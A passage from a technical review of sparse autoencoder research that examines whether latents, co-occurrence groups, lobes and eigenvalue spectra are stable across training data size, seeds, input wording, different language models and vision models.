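Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data directly. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one to an SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the shared latents increased as follows:

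| SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK, 16,384 latents | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU, 65,536 latents | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so an SAE can reconstruct well long before its decoder directions settle. Peter and Søgaard trained their TopK SAEs on 50 million tokens, so many of the decoder vectors may still have been changing when training ended, and the slopes of the spectrum they measured may not be final.

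Even the smallest BatchTopK SAE had latents with recognisable counterparts in the large one. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although usually with a cosine below 0.7. Some of this similarity may come from shared initial weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show for the ReLU SAEs, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. The experiment therefore measures how much data a dictionary needs, and can't replace a comparison of seeds.

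### Sets of latents that change with the wording

Groups based on co-occurrence also depend on which latents reliably fire together in a single SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this by varying the input to a fixed SAE. It used 200 sequences of phrases, each built by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and recorded which latents were active on the noun in each phrase.

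Typically, 20 to 60% of the noun's latents switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but models of up to 27 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable earlier in the model's computation. On the noun, about 80% of these had pre-activation values close to zero, and few had strongly negative ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* doubts that absorption is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost latents at similar rates.

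This makes groups built from single tokens or short phrases fragile, since a small change in wording can remove a link between two latents. Lobes should be less affected, because a latent that fails to fire on one noun has many other chances to fire within a block of 256 tokens.

### From one language model to another

Comparing dictionaries from different models is harder because their spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. A cosine between a vector from Gemma 2 2B and one from Gemma 2 9B has no meaning. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead paired latents by how they fire and then compared the arrangement of the paired decoder vectors:

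1. Run the same text through both models, and pair each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose activations correlate with it most.
2. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs that reuse a latent.
3. Compare the two sets of decoder vectors with measures that ignore rotation.
4. Repeat the comparison with random pairings as a null model.

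One measure, SVCCA, reduces each set to its main directions, finds the linear combinations of coordinates that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages their correlations. The other, RSA, computes the distances between all latents in one dictionary and between their partners in the other, then takes the rank correlation of the two lists of distances.

SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, but random pairings gave 0.0004. Middle layers matched best, and layer 0 never matched better than chance.

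A high SVCCA score is compatible with a low RSA score. SVCCA allows each dictionary to be stretched as well as rotated, so a high score means that a linear map carries one arrangement roughly onto the other. A high RSA score requires the distances between features to agree. Most decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the order of their distances is largely noise, and we should expect a low RSA score even if close neighbours match well.

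Latents on particular topics matched too. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the SVCCA score was 0.65 for 126 calendar latents and 0.83 for 24 emotion latents, compared with 0.07 and 0.15 for random pairings within the same groups. The smaller group has the higher baseline because linear combinations can fit a few points by chance. Between the first and second generations of Gemma, however, the match for 21 country latents was not statistically significant.

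These scores cover only the pairs of latents that passed the filters, typically about 20%. Random pairing is also a lenient null model. Scoring above it shows that latents with similar uses occupy corresponding places, but that could be because the two models were trained on similar text. And because SVCCA allows stretching, it can't show whether two dictionaries have the same eigenvalue spectrum.

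### Vision models

Some of the large-scale patterns also appear in dictionaries for image models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that many decoder vectors for DINOv2 are closely aligned, and that groups used for the same task, such as estimating depth, concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) shows clusters in a 16,000-latent dictionary for the same model, including one for the ears, eyebrows and cheeks of animals. Archetypal SAEs tie decoder vectors to examples from the data to make them more stable, so these clusters don't depend on the standard SAE recipe.

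Co-occurrence was less consistent across SAE designs. Hindupur and colleagues trained small SAEs on DINOv2's activations for images from ten classes. Latents for different concepts fired together widely in the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, but only certain pairs did so in the authors' own design, SpaDE. Lobes built from co-occurrence could therefore change with the SAE design even when the model and data stay the same.

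### What should return at each scale?

A parallelogram needs four particular latents. In the Gemma dictionary with 56% stable latents, four latents drawn at random would all be stable only about 10% of the time. The odds may be better for real crystals, since related latents tend to be crowded and crowded latents return more often.

A parallelogram might not survive in another run even if all four of its latents have matches there. Suppose $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ form an exact parallelogram, with $a$ perpendicular to $b$ and $c$ perpendicular to $d$. Each has a counterpart in the other run with a cosine of 0.7, and the remaining parts of the counterparts are unrelated. The cosine between the differences $b-a$ and $d-c$ then falls from 1 to 0.49, about the same as for two unrelated differences that start at the same latent. Most matches are closer than this, but counting crystals still requires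 a stricter threshold than counting latents.

A lobe can reappear in another run even if none of its latents do. In the earlier example of random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, every code vector is shifted by 1/48 along one direction. If two runs each had 8,192 code latents and none in common, the averages of their code vectors would still have a cosine of about 0.78, because averaging cancels most of the noise in individual vectors but keeps the common shift. To test for this in a real model, researchers could train a classifier to recognise the code lobe in one SAE and apply it to an SAE trained with a different seed. The dictionaries don't need to be aligned first, because both lie in the same activation space.

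The spectrum depends even less on individual latents. Suppose one run has three perpendicular decoder vectors $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and another has

$$\frac{-d_1+2d_2+2d_3}{3}, \qquad \frac{2d_1-d_2+2d_3}{3}, \qquad \frac{2d_1+2d_2-d_3}{3}$$

These also have length one and are perpendicular to each other. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no latent counts as shared. But the sets have the same mean and add the same term to the covariance matrix, so replacing one with the other leaves the spectrum unchanged. Their clouds would have the same shape, though the two sets would not give equally sparse codes for the same activations.

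The seed experiments described here compared latents and subspaces but did not recompute lobes or spectrum slopes. The best evidence that the uneven spectrum returns is indirect. Peter and Søgaard found an uneven spectrum at three widths in another layer of Gemma 2 2B, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* found one in a vision model. Neither study reproduced the slopes that Li and colleagues measured or tested whether the middle layers are steepest.
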